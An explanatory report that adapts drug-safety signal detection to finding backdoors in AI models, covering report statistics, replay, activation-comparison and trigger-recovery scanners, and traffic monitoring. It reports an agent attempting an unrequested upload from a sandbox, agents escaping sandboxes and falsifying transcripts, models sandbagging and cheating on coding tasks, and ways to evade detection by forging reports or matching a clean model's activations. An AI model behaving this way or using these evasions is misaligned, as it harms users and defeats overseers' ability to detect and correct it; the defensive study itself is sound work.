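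Patients give similar reasons for not reporting. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, found that ignorance was a factor in 10 of 13 studies. Three of the studies linked reporting to education, and in all three the better-educated patients reported more.

Users of AI models probably have the same reasons for not reporting problems, and at least one more. A programmer who gets a bad answer can ask the model to try again, which takes a few seconds, while a report takes minutes.

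### Which gaps cancel out

Under-reporting does not always distort the ROR, as van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002), in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems*, showed. Let r be the chance that someone reports a fault, with a separate value for each of the four cells a, b, c and d in the earlier two-by-two table. A simplified version of their algebra is:

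reported ROR = true ROR × (r_a × r_d) ÷ (r_b × r_c)

If users of model X report every kind of fault half as readily as other users, r_a and r_b both halve and the ROR stays the same. If people report unrequested uploads from any model three times as readily as other faults, r_a and r_c both triple and the ROR again stays the same. The ROR is wrong only if people are unusually likely or unlikely to report unrequested uploads from model X in particular.

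Van der Heijden and colleagues give the example of hair loss, which doctors expect from chemotherapy and rarely report. They report it more often for terbinafine, an antifungal that many patients take for a cosmetic nail problem. Hair loss therefore makes up too small a share of the reports on chemotherapy and too large a share of those on terbinafine. Similarly, people who expect a cheap model to write bad code may not bother to report it, which would hide a backdoor that makes the code worse. A news story about uploads by model X has the opposite effect. If it triples the reporting of those uploads alone, the ROR in the upload example rises from 9.9 to about 30, and the same tripling would give a model with no excess of uploads an ROR of 3.

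Even when the missing reports cancel out, they make the estimate less certain. If users of model X sent only half as many reports, the 12 upload reports would become six. The ROR would still be 9.9, but its 95% confidence interval would widen from 5.3–18.3 to 4.2–22.9.

### Five common distortions

Noguchi and colleagues describe the first four distortions in the table. Duplicates are the fifth.

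| Distortion | In drug reports | Effect | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber effect | Reports increase for about two years after launch, then decline | Raises early counts and lowers later ones | Users examine a new model closely, then lose interest |
| Notoriety | Publicity about a reaction brings in more reports of it | Raises the drug's ratio | A news story about uploads by model X |
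| Ripple effect | Reports also increase for similar drugs | Raises the similar drugs' ratios and lowers the first drug's | Users start reporting uploads by the developer's other models |
| Masking | Many reports link the same reaction to other drugs | Lowers the drug's ratio | One badly designed app produces hundreds of upload reports |
| Duplicates | Several reports describe one case | Usually raises the ratio | A user tells the app's maker, the developer and a regulator |

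The Weber effect is not universal, since *Diverging Safety Signals* found it for only one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The effect would not change a ratio if reports of every kind rose and fell together, but the mix of reports can change too. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* (Matsuda, Aoki and colleagues, 2015) studied five drugs from one manufacturer. For all five, serious reactions made up a larger share of the reports after the first six months. If AI users behave the same way, few will still be reporting minor faults when a backdoor activates a year after release. That might make a dramatic payload easier to notice and a subtle one harder.

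Ripple effects could mislead an investigator about a model's lineage. If a story about model X prompts people to report uploads by its sister models, the investigator may conclude that all of them inherited a backdoor.

Masking can hide a strong signal completely. If a badly designed app adds 600 upload reports to the 60 already in the database for other models, the PRR for model X falls from 9.8 to 0.9, although model X's behavior has not changed.

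### Correcting the counts

An analyst can correct for some biased reporting by restricting the comparison, either by dropping all reports that arrived after a news story or by comparing model X only with models that have been on the market equally long. The comparison models must attract similar reporting without sharing the fault. Release dates are easy to find, but models with similar users often have the same base model and so may share the fault. Dropping later reports works only if enough people reported the problem before it became news.

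Stratifying means calculating the ratio separately within groups, such as countries or age bands, and combining the results. Van der Heijden and colleagues did this by sex for the painkiller diclofenac and severe allergic reactions. The ROR was 12.4 for men, 10.0 for women and 10.8 for both together, and the gap between the sexes was small enough to be due to chance. A difference in how readily men and women report therefore couldn't explain the signal.

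This approach works only if reports record the group and people within each group report the suspected combination as readily as the other figures would predict. Drug reports often leave out the information needed to identify the group. In *Disproportionality analysis of adverse event reporting with aspirin, statins, and their co-exposure*, 42% of the American reports gave no age, and only 21 of 31 signals remained when the researchers used only complete reports. AI software could automatically record the model version, date and language, but not how carefully the user checked the answer, which may matter more.

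An analyst can undo masking by removing the product that dominates the reports of an event. Removing the 600 reports from the badly designed app brings the PRR for model X back to 9.8. But the analyst has to know that those reports had a separate cause. If every model sometimes uploads files without being asked, removing the models with the most reports makes the background rate look too low and model X look too suspicious. Noguchi and colleagues mention an alternative, regression methods that estimate the effects of many drugs at once.

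Backdoors can make duplicate reports harder to identify. People who maintain drug databases look for reports that agree on details such as the patient's age, the drug and the date, because they expect separate cases to differ. But a backdoor may produce the same command for 12 different users. A filter that compares the text of the reports could then merge 12 real incidents into one, and the analyst would lose the signal. Matching on a session number would avoid this, if the report includes one. Failing to remove real duplicates is also a problem, because five upload reports were enough to flag model X in the earlier example, so two incidents that each reach the database three times would be enough too.

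### Estimating the missing cases

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then catching a second batch and counting the marked ones. The same method, called capture–recapture, can estimate unreported harms from two overlapping lists:

total cases = cases on list 1 × cases on list 2 ÷ cases on both

Suppose users report 60 unrequested uploads, an audit of session logs finds 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 40 ÷ 12, or 200 uploads.

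The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other, and that every case could have appeared on either. AI faults could easily break both assumptions, because users and auditors are both more likely to spot obvious faults. Suppose a backdoor fires 1,000 times but only 100 firings have a visible effect. If users and auditors independently find half of those each, they have 50 each and 25 in common. The estimate is then 100, which leaves out the 900 firings with no visible effect.

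A simpler way to measure under-reporting is to compare the rate of reports with the rate found by active checking. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions found per 10,000 doses used in an active study. A developer could likewise compare reports per million sessions with the rate of faults in a random sample of sessions. This works only for faults that the people checking the sample can recognise.

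### Calibrating against faults the model can't cause

Some distortions affect many kinds of event at once, so they also show up in negative controls. Schuemie and colleagues used such controls to correct for this bias, a method called empirical calibration. Their controls for the influenza vaccine were 93 health problems, including a bruised toe and hepatitis C. They used American health records to calculate how much more often each problem occurred after vaccination than expected.

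Without bias, these ratios would differ from 1 only by chance. When the researchers took the expected rates from the previous year, the ratios varied much more widely and tended to be too high. They fitted a normal distribution to the bias on a logarithmic scale, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They then judged each new ratio against this distribution instead of against 1:

z = (ln(ratio) − μ) ÷ √(σ² + s²)

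Here s is the standard error of the log ratio, and a z above 1.64 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

Suppose reports of unrequested uploads double after a developer releases a new model version, with s = 0.315. Without calibration, z is 2.2, which looks like a signal. But the developer also made the app's "report" button more visible, and the control complaints, about billing errors and forgotten passwords, typically rose by 35%. If these controls give μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4, calibration lowers z to 0.8 and the signal disappears. A tenfold increase in upload reports would still give a calibrated z of 3.9.

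Schuemie and colleagues also combined calibration with MaxSPRT. In the simulations that set the critical value, they drew a random bias from the fitted distribution at each check and multiplied the expected count by it, so the critical value allows for both repeated testing and bias. The table shows the share of negative controls that raised a false alarm during nine monthly checks, against a target of 5%.

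| Correction | Compared with the previous year's rates | Compared with the same patients at other times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

In the comparison with the previous year, calibration reduced false alarms more than MaxSPRT did, but neither was enough alone. Comparing patients with themselves had already removed most of the bias. In simulations with bias, calibration often made the test miss more real harms. The researchers could not measure this effect in the health records because their study included no harms that the vaccine was known to cause.

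Calibration assumes that the bias in the suspected harm comes from the same distribution as the bias in the controls. Schuemie and colleagues call this "a leap of faith", but a smaller one than assuming there is no bias. For AI reports, the assumption is reasonable when the bias comes from making the report button more visible, which affects complaints of every kind, but it fails when the bias comes from a news story about uploads, which leaves complaints about billing unchanged. Calibration also typically requires 50 to 100 controls, and it's hard to think of that many complaints that a change of model could not affect.

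### Loud faults and silent ones

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026), users complained online that the model endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not identified the problem before release, but it withdrew the update by 29 April, about a week after the complaints began.

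Nobody needed a formal reporting system or statistics to detect this fault, because it seemed to affect everyone and users could show it in a funny or alarming screenshot. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter aggregated the complaints by showing how many people shared them. They contrast this with Reddit posts about people who developed spiritual delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT. Those cases also reached national magazines, but as stories about individuals, and they did not lead to as decisive a response. The problem was probably also harder to fix, since many of the cases had begun before the update.

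A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code would not draw complaints like these, because the code runs and the user is satisfied. If an intruder exploits the flaw months later, the company may never trace the breach to that line of code, let alone learn that a model wrote it.

Reweighting the reports cannot correct for flaws that users don't notice. In the earlier date-trigger example, users notice 50 of 500,000 flawed queries a month and report 2.5 on average. An analyst who knows that people report 5% of the faults they notice can divide 2.5 by 0.05 to recover the 50 noticed faults. To estimate all 500,000, the analyst would also need to know that users notice only one flawed query in 10,000, and the reports contain no information about that. If no reports arrive, the corrected estimate is zero, whatever the multiplier. Hazell and Shakir's 94% under-reporting estimate has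 the same limitation because it covers only reactions that researchers found.

### Forged reports

Someone may also distort the reports on purpose. Dai and colleagues warn of review bombing, in which a crowd floods a site with hostile reviews. A competitor could do the same to a rival's model with only a few forged reports. In the upload example, a clean model with 2,000 reports would have about one upload report by chance. Four forged reports would raise the count to five, enough for a flag under Evans's thresholds.

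An attacker who has planted a backdoor in model X could hide it by forging reports. About 235 false upload reports on other models would push model X's PRR below 2. The attacker could also discredit the real reports by burying them among obvious fakes. If 200 obviously fake reports about model X are added to the 12 real ones, a reviewer who reads 20 at random has a 29% chance of seeing no real ones.

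Report counts can change without any forgery. From November 2010, a public campaign in Japan promoted several vaccines, and its guidance warned that people might faint after the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine. *Characteristics of Adverse Events Following Immunization Reporting in Children* suggests that this warning increased reports of fainting. Company representatives in Japan also visit hospitals regularly during a drug's first six months on the market to ask about reactions. Matsuda and colleagues found that reports peaked in that period for three of the five drugs they studied. An attacker could similarly increase reports with one viral post that asks people to look out for a particular fault.

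Companies can distort reports too. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases in which drug companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported to regulators. An AI developer could do the same by classifying a model's unrequested uploads as "network error".

The main defence is to check the reports. The US vaccine database accepts reports from anyone, whether or not the vaccine could plausibly have caused the event, according to *Reports of Guillain-Barré Syndrome After COVID-19 Vaccination in the United States*. Trained staff then code each report, using any medical records they obtain through follow-up. Investigators can also apply a strict case definition. *Post-licensure safety surveillance of 9-valent human papillomavirus vaccine* describes 42 reports of possible Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Of these, 28 lacked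 enough information or did not fit the definition. Some of the 28 may have been real cases with poor records, so failing the check doesn't show that a report was forged.

For AI, a case definition could require a session log showing that a file left the user's computer without a request to send it. A developer that runs the model itself can check the log against its own records, so a forger would need a real session. If the forger told the model to upload a file and then deleted that instruction from the report, the developer's copy would still show it. With an open-weight model, the user controls both the model and the log, and nobody else has a copy. A regulator also can't rely only on the developer's copy if the developer has something to hide.

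Stricter checks also discourage honest reporters. Many doctors and patients already say reporting is too much work, and requiring a complete log would add more. The software could attach the log automatically if the user agrees, but some users will refuse because the log contains their company's code or their own medical questions.

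## After an alarm, how can a backdoor be told from an ordinary fault?

The 12 upload reports on model X are too many to be explained by chance, but they could come from a backdoor, a badly designed backup feature or malicious instructions on a web page. Collecting more reports won't show which. An investigator has to work out what caused individual cases, as drug assessors have done for decades.

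### How drug assessors judge a single case

Suppose a patient starts an antibiotic on Monday and has a rash by Wednesday. The assessor checks the timing first, because a rash that began on Sunday can't be due to the drug. Then they look for other explanations, such as a virus or a second medicine. If the rash clears once the patient stops the antibiotic, assessors call that a positive dechallenge. If the rash returns when the patient takes the drug again, they call that a positive rechallenge, which is usually the most persuasive evidence in a single case.

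The Naranjo scale, a ten-question form published in 1981, turns these judgements into points. A case gets two points if the reaction began after the drug was given, two if nothing else could explain it, one if it improved when the drug was withdrawn and two if it returned on re-exposure. The patient with the rash could score 7, which counts as "probable", while "definite" requires at least 9. The points are a convention and don't translate into a probability.

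Both tests have limits in medicine. A rash may clear on its own, and stopping a drug doesn't undo a heart attack. Doctors rarely rechallenge a patient on purpose after a serious reaction, because the second one could be worse. Most rechallenges happen by accident, or because the patient needs the drug.

### Replay as rechallenge

Replay, the AI counterpart of rechallenge, means running the same model again on a recorded input to see whether the behaviour returns.

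| Question | Drug case | AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Did the reaction follow the first dose? | Did the upload follow the suspected trigger in the session log? |
| Other causes | Illness, other medicines | Instructions on a web page, faults in the app or its tools |
| Dechallenge | Stop the drug | Run the task without the suspected trigger, or on an earlier version |
| Rechallenge | Give the drug again | Run the task again with the trigger restored |

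Replay is cheaper than rechallenge and harms nobody if the investigator runs it on an isolated machine. Each run starts from an exact copy of the model, so nothing carries over from the previous one. The investigator can repeat a task a thousand times, changing one detail at a time.

Repeated replays matter because many backdoors don't fire reliably. Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor may have fired on roughly 8% of tries. At that rate, a single replay has a 92% chance of looking normal, and the investigator would need 36 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

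Replay can also expose payloads that are practically impossible to find in reports. Suppose a model writes faulty code on 5% of tasks in English and on 15% of the same tasks in French. Users would notice few of those faults, but an investigator could check every output. With about 140 tasks in each language, the investigator would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the two fault rates.

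A faithful replay, however, needs the exact model version, everything the model received (including the app's hidden instructions and the replies from its tools) and the settings that control random word choice. If the log omits the date the app put in the prompt, a date-triggered backdoor stays dormant and the investigator may wrongly close the case. For a hosted model, usually only the developer has everything needed for a replay, but anyone with the session log can download the same open-weight model file and try. So although reports about open-weight models are harder to count, the models themselves are easier to investigate, as a case in October 2026 showed.

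### The Qwen upload

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, described the case in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October. It was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no internet access. Cohere used a Microsoft benchmark for agents that do a security analyst's job. The model had to write a rule for detecting malicious scripts that an attacker downloads with the program curl into a temporary folder and then runs.

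Writing an antivirus rule doesn't require exploring the machine. But Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing*, reports that Qwen listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools were installed and read the network settings. It then issued a command to upload a file to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing, and the sandbox blocked the connection. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Просили написать правило для антивируса — получили curl-запрос в Пекин*, says the file held only a made-up test string. He adds that the model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, and referred there to an earlier exchange that never took place. An investigator therefore can't take a model's own account of a session as evidence of what caused its behavior.

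Cohere put the rate at fewer than one call in 100,000 across its tests. According to Constantin, the company estimated that 10 million agent turns a week might include as many as 100 attempts. With the illustrative chances of noticing and reporting used earlier, 100 attempts a week would lead to about one report every two weeks.

Some of the drug assessor's questions have clear answers here. The sandbox had no internet connection, so instructions on a live web page can't have been the cause. The task itself may have influenced the model, since it mentioned curl and a temporary folder, and the model's odd steps involved both. The rechallenge was negative, as the model wrote a correct detection rule when Cohere ran the same prompt again. But one clean run is weak evidence, because it would be the expected result even if this prompt led to an upload one time in ten. It would take 30 clean runs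 to make a rate that high unlikely.

Cohere also tried to find the trigger by giving the model the beginning of its own command and sampling hundreds of completions. The model wrote an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys in 23% to 36% of them, which Cohere interprets as an attempt to obtain credentials. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with a host on Cohere's watchlist from 0.5% to 23%.

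If these percentages all refer to the same sets of completions, watchlist hosts made up about one in eight of the addresses before the change and one in four after it. Most of the rise in watchlist hosts came from the model writing more addresses of every kind, as one would expect after a download option was added.

Users may have seen related behaviour earlier. Constantin mentions an August post on the forum Hacker News about a Qwen3.8 model producing signed Alibaba Cloud storage links that nobody had requested. In September, an agent project logged 11 fetches of addresses on one Alibaba host. These reports are useful because they came from people unconnected with Cohere's test, but they involve links and downloads, not uploads of users' files.

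### Who had an interest, and what critics objected to

Cohere sells its own models to businesses and governments and competes with Qwen (Reuters, *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, 2026), so an alarming result about a free Chinese model could bring it customers. *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that within hours developers and researchers on X were calling the experiment limited, flawed and subject to a conflict of interest. Other critics objected that the prompts in the follow-up tests had steered the model towards suspicious answers. Cohere did publish its logs and a script for reproducing the tests, so outsiders could check its work.

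Cohere said it could not tell whether it had found a deliberate backdoor or a leftover from training, for example from logs of agents working in Alibaba's own test environments. If developers there routinely checked uploads by sending a dummy file to a company storage address, a model trained on uncleaned records of those sessions could learn to write the same command.

Alibaba had not commented by 27 October or answered questions from two news outlets, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*. By then people had downloaded the model more than three million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Others had made compressed copies and coding versions, which may have inherited the behaviour.

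### What 64 replays could and couldn't measure

Three days after Cohere's post, the security company Check Point published a replay of the incident in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Check Point gave the model the recorded session, cut off just before the destination in the upload command, and had it finish the command 64 times. Wes (2026) reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the completions named 52 different hosts, some of them invalid or apparently local.

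This is good evidence against a backdoor that sends files to one fixed address. If 52 different hosts appeared in 64 completions, none can have appeared more than 13 times, or in 20% of completions. An attacker who wants to receive stolen files needs the model to write a working address, and would presumably train it to do so more reliably. The result is weaker evidence against other designs. A backdoor might supply the address only in a context that the replay didn't include, or it might be meant to disrupt work, so that the destination wouldn't matter.

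Check Point also tried starting earlier in the session and found that swapping the order of curl and wget, two download programs, in the model's check for available tools changed how often it then wrote a network command with curl. Such sensitivity to wording fits a model that is continuing a familiar-looking log, but a backdoor with an exact trigger could show it too.

Neither experiment can show how often the model starts an upload that nobody asked for, a limit that Check Point acknowledges. The probability of a complete upload command is a product:

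chance of upload to host H = chance of starting an upload × chance of choosing H once started

A replay that begins in the middle of the command sets the first factor, the chance that the model starts such a command unaided, to 1. If one model starts an unrequested upload in one task in 100,000 and another in one task in ten, but both choose destinations in the same way, 64 replays from the middle of the command could not distinguish them, though the second is 10,000 times as dangerous. Cohere's 23% likewise applies only once the model has reached that point. If it did so unaided in one call in 100,000, it would write a watchlist host in only about two calls per million.

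To measure the first factor, an investigator has to start from the original task, before the model has used any tool. If one run in 100,000 leads to an upload, seeing ten uploads takes about a million runs. Working in stages could reduce that number. For example, the overall rate would be one in 100,000 if one run in 1,000 began to explore the machine, one in 20 of those went on to check for transfer tools, and one in five of those started an upload. The investigator could then see about ten cases of each step with 10,000 full runs, 200 replays from the point where exploring begins, and 50 from the tool check. The replays would have to start from several different sessions, because any one session may be unusual. The estimate would not include uploads that the model reaches by another route.

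### Comparing the model with a clean relative

Replay works best when the investigator suspects a particular trigger. An investigator with access to the model's weights can also compare its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, with those of a similar model presumed clean.

Kumar compared the date-triggered model described earlier with the same model before the tampering. The method gives both models the same text and subtracts one set of activations from the other. It then trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network describes each difference, a long list of numbers, as a combination of a few active features chosen from thousands. A feature that becomes active only when the prompt gives the year as 2024 would point to the backdoor.

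Kumar found such a feature in a test with 2,500 prompts, 500 of which contained the trigger. The best feature flagged 125 prompts, all of which had the trigger, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%. Recall could not have been higher, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 prompts. The feature's strongest activations reliably marked the trigger in this test, but these figures don't estimate a working monitor's detection rate.

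A crosscoder, which learns from both models' activations side by side rather than from the difference between them, performed poorly. At the main layer tested, its best feature detected 0.6% of the triggered prompts in one version of the backdoored model and none in the other. The best result at any layer was 15%, and more than a third of those flags were false. Kumar tested an older type of crosscoder, and a newer type might do better.

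Kumar also used the known trigger to choose the best feature from up to 30,720 candidates. Someone inspecting a model without a suspected trigger couldn't do that, but after an alarm, an investigator can guess at the trigger from the reports. If uploads cluster in French requests, the investigator can label prompts as French or not and look for features that separate the two groups. Many harmless features will separate them, because a model has to process French differently, so the investigator would still need to find one that appears in the suspect model but not in its relative. The evidence so far comes from one backdoor in one very small model, for which 40% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned.

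### Making a clean copy to compare with

Often there is no clean version of the suspect model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, proposed in September a way to make a substitute. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for those on which the two disagree. The main score for a prompt is

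score = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a score near 0 means that the models agree.

The researchers tested 12 suspect models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on the same pool of 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group on one subject. Eight of the models had backdoors. One backdoor made the model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. No group in the pool contained that exact trigger, but the group on Harry Potter in general ranked first, so an investigator who knew nothing about the backdoor would at least have known to look at that subject.

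On separate prompts that did contain the triggers, the eight backdoored models scored 7 to 205 standard deviations higher than on ordinary prompts. An investigator wouldn't have those prompts, so the ranking of the 518 groups is the more realistic test. The researchers rated each ranking on a scale where 1 means all the relevant groups were at the top. The eight models' rankings scored 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order.

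Results for behaviours other than backdoors were uneven. The method did well on a model that deliberately failed multiple-choice tests. For political censorship, it gave a modest signal in one Chinese model, but no relevant group reached the top ten in another, from DeepSeek. It ranked the right group first for a model that cheated on coding tasks, but nearly all of that model's later training had been on graded tasks, so the method may have detected that training rather than the cheating.

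An attacker who knows about the method can train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to a clean model's. The researchers tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor, with an increasing penalty for differences in activations on ordinary prompts and on prompts that nearly matched the trigger.

| Strength of penalty | Fires with the trigger | Fires without it | Rank of the Harry Potter group |
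|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the attacker can't hide the signal without giving up the backdoor. That seems too optimistic, because a backdoor that fires on 48% of triggered requests would still suit many attackers, and few investigators would read down to the 31st group without a reason. A backdoor that fires on 8% of near-miss prompts would produce more reports, though.

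Reports and inspection can support each other. The top 5% of the list contains 26 groups, too many to treat each as a serious lead. But if the reports already point to French requests, the group of French prompts would appear among those 26 by chance only about one time in 20.

A random string is a much harder trigger to find, because no prompts resemble it and so ordinary prompts won't lead to it. The comparison may still flag a prompt that contains the string, which helps if the investigator has a log of the incident. The researchers also used a single AI model to write the prompts and judge which groups were relevant, and they deliberately placed a few groups near the triggers. They have no results for models much larger than 9 billion parameters.

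### Recovering the trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft, instead describes a scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger itself. Models sometimes memorise training data, including poisoned examples. The scanner gets the suspect model to reproduce fragments of what it memorised, looks for possible triggers in them, and tests each one. A real trigger has characteristic effects on the model's output probabilities and on its attention heads, which determine which earlier words influence the next one. The scanner needs no training and no clean related model, only the ability to run the suspect model and read its internal values.

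*Sleeper agents: Training and detecting backdoors in Mistral-7B* reports that the Microsoft team worked with seven models, ranging from Gemma-3-270m (270 million parameters) to OpenHermes-13B (13 billion). A recovered trigger would be ideal for replay, because the investigator could add it to an ordinary task, remove it, and count how often the backdoor fires.

The approach depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues applied the scanner to a backdoor they had trained and found only weak signs of memorisation, though the signs were stronger when they combined the scanner with their own method. If a model learned a harmful behaviour from ordinary data, there may be no example for the scanner to recover.

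All these methods can also flag harmless behaviour. A model that answers in Spanish when told to do so has, in a sense, a trigger and a response. An inspector has to pick out the conditional behaviours that nobody would want from the huge number that users rely on. A clean inspection doesn't prove that a model is safe either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are backdoors that no efficient method can find.

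### Intent, contamination or accident

If replay confirms the behaviour and inspection finds an internal difference, the investigator knows that the model has the fault but not how it got there. Someone may have planted it, the training data may have been contaminated with harmful material that the developer didn't notice, or the model may make this mistake without any particular source.

| Evidence | Planted | Contamination | Ordinary error |
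|---|---|---|---|
| Destination of an upload | A working address that someone controls | Addresses found in the training data | Varied, often invalid |
| When it happens | Under a narrow condition | In tasks that resemble the source material | Across many kinds of task |
| Training data | Examples that pair a trigger with a payload | Logs or pages that contain the behaviour | No clear source |
| Retraining without the suspect data | Behaviour disappears | Behaviour disappears | Behaviour remains |

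For training data, the closest equivalent to a dechallenge (stopping a drug to see whether the reaction goes away) is retraining without the suspect data, which a developer can try on a smaller model first. But the result would be the same whether someone planted the data or it got in by accident. Lineage records can narrow the search. If the base model already has the behaviour, the source lies in pretraining. If the behaviour first appears after one round of fine-tuning, the likely sources are the few datasets used in that round and the people who supplied them.

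A dataset full of triggers and payloads doesn't show that the developer meant any harm. *The Trigger in the Haystack* includes a case in which a user unknowingly adds poisoned data to a training set. The person who wrote the data may have had a purpose that nobody at the company shared. A careful attacker could also imitate an accident, for instance by hiding the payload in data that looks like ordinary agent logs. The evidence of intent is in access records, messages and contracts, which outsiders can't obtain by testing a model.

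In the Qwen case, the public evidence fits contamination or ordinary error better than a planted backdoor. The destinations varied, some could not have received a file, and the upload contained a dummy string instead of anything worth stealing. This evidence doesn't rule out a backdoor whose trigger nobody has found yet. Alibaba could test the contamination explanation by searching its training data for the Beijing address and the dummy string. If both appeared in old records of routine upload checks, contamination would explain most of the behavior.

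## Does monitoring a model's traffic find what reports miss?

Reports miss harms that nobody notices, so drug regulators also use active surveillance, searching records of how drugs are used for signs of harm. A developer that runs its own model has similar records in its traffic, meaning the requests, answers and tool calls that pass through its computers.

### Searching health records

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up the Vaccine Safety Datalink in 1990 with several large healthcare organisations. The organisations' records show who received which vaccine on which day and who later needed treatment, so analysts know how many people were exposed and can calculate rates.

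In 2010, Nicola Klein and colleagues compared a combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine with separate measles-mumps-rubella and chickenpox shots given on the same day. Among children aged 12 to 23 months, fever-related seizures 7 to 10 days later were about twice as common after the combined vaccine. They estimated the difference at one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses. Spontaneous reports could not have supplied this figure because they don't include a count of doses given. Between 2% and 5% of young children have such a seizure at some point, so a single case, like a heart attack in someone taking rofecoxib, raised little suspicion.

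In 2007, three years after rofecoxib was withdrawn, Congress told the FDA to build an active surveillance system for medicines. In the resulting Sentinel system, insurers and healthcare networks keep their records on their own computers in a common format. The FDA sends them a program, and they run it and return mostly summary counts.

Dabigatran, a blood thinner approved in 2010, soon attracted many reports of serious and fatal bleeding. The reports left open whether it caused more bleeding than warfarin, the older alternative, because all blood thinners can cause bleeding and doctors may have stopped reporting it for warfarin. FDA staff used Sentinel's pilot version to compare new users of the two drugs, and published the results in 2013. Per 100,000 days of treatment, there were 1.6 gut bleeds on dabigatran and 3.5 on warfarin. The rates for bleeds inside the skull were 0.8 and 2.4.

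This comparison didn't correct for differences between the two groups of patients, such as age. A later FDA study of about 134,000 older patients corrected for such differences and found 28% more major gut bleeding on dabigatran, but about two-thirds less bleeding inside the skull. An analyst who knows the exposure can calculate rates, but comparing them without correcting for differences between the groups can mislead.

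### What a developer can monitor

| Method | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | A batch of conversations | Groups of similar conversations with short labels |
| Classifier | Answers, tool calls or the model's written reasoning | A risk score, with an alarm above a set level |
| Comparison with a reference | A live answer and a trusted one | A measure of how much they differ |
| Activation monitor | Numbers the model computes internally | A risk score or a description in words |

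Anthropic introduced its clustering system, Clio, in 2024. A Claude model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Software represents the meaning of each summary as a list of numbers and groups summaries with similar lists. Claude labels each group, and analysts see the labels and counts instead of the conversations. According to Anthropic, Clio exposed a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. In 2025, the company described a related method for agents that operate a computer. This method summarises each session and then summarises the summaries.

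Dai and colleagues note that Clio is meant to find patterns of use that nobody thought to look for. They add that a collection of all conversations, unlike a collection of reports, isn't limited to cases where someone thought something was wrong. A rare backdoor is therefore easy to miss. If Clio sorted 100 million conversations into 10,000 groups, the average group would hold 10,000 conversations, and 100 in which the backdoor fired would make up only 1% of such a group even if they all landed in the same one. When the backdoor produced a flawed database query, the summary would probably show only that the user asked for a query.

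Classifiers look for a harm that someone has described in advance. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later said that the monitor it now runs on its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, according to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026). The monitor wasn't running at the time, and OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what the agents had done.

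The agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed better ones. A monitor therefore needs records that the agent can't edit.

Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

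Developers can monitor a model's activations on live traffic instead of only after an alarm. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier, Paper Highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic's probes use all of a model's layers and classify the request and answer together, while Google DeepMind's use one middle layer and classify only the request. Both companies designed their probes to catch people misusing a model, for example to make weapons or attack computers. Results on misuse don't show how well a probe would detect a backdoor, where the request may be innocent and the model at fault.

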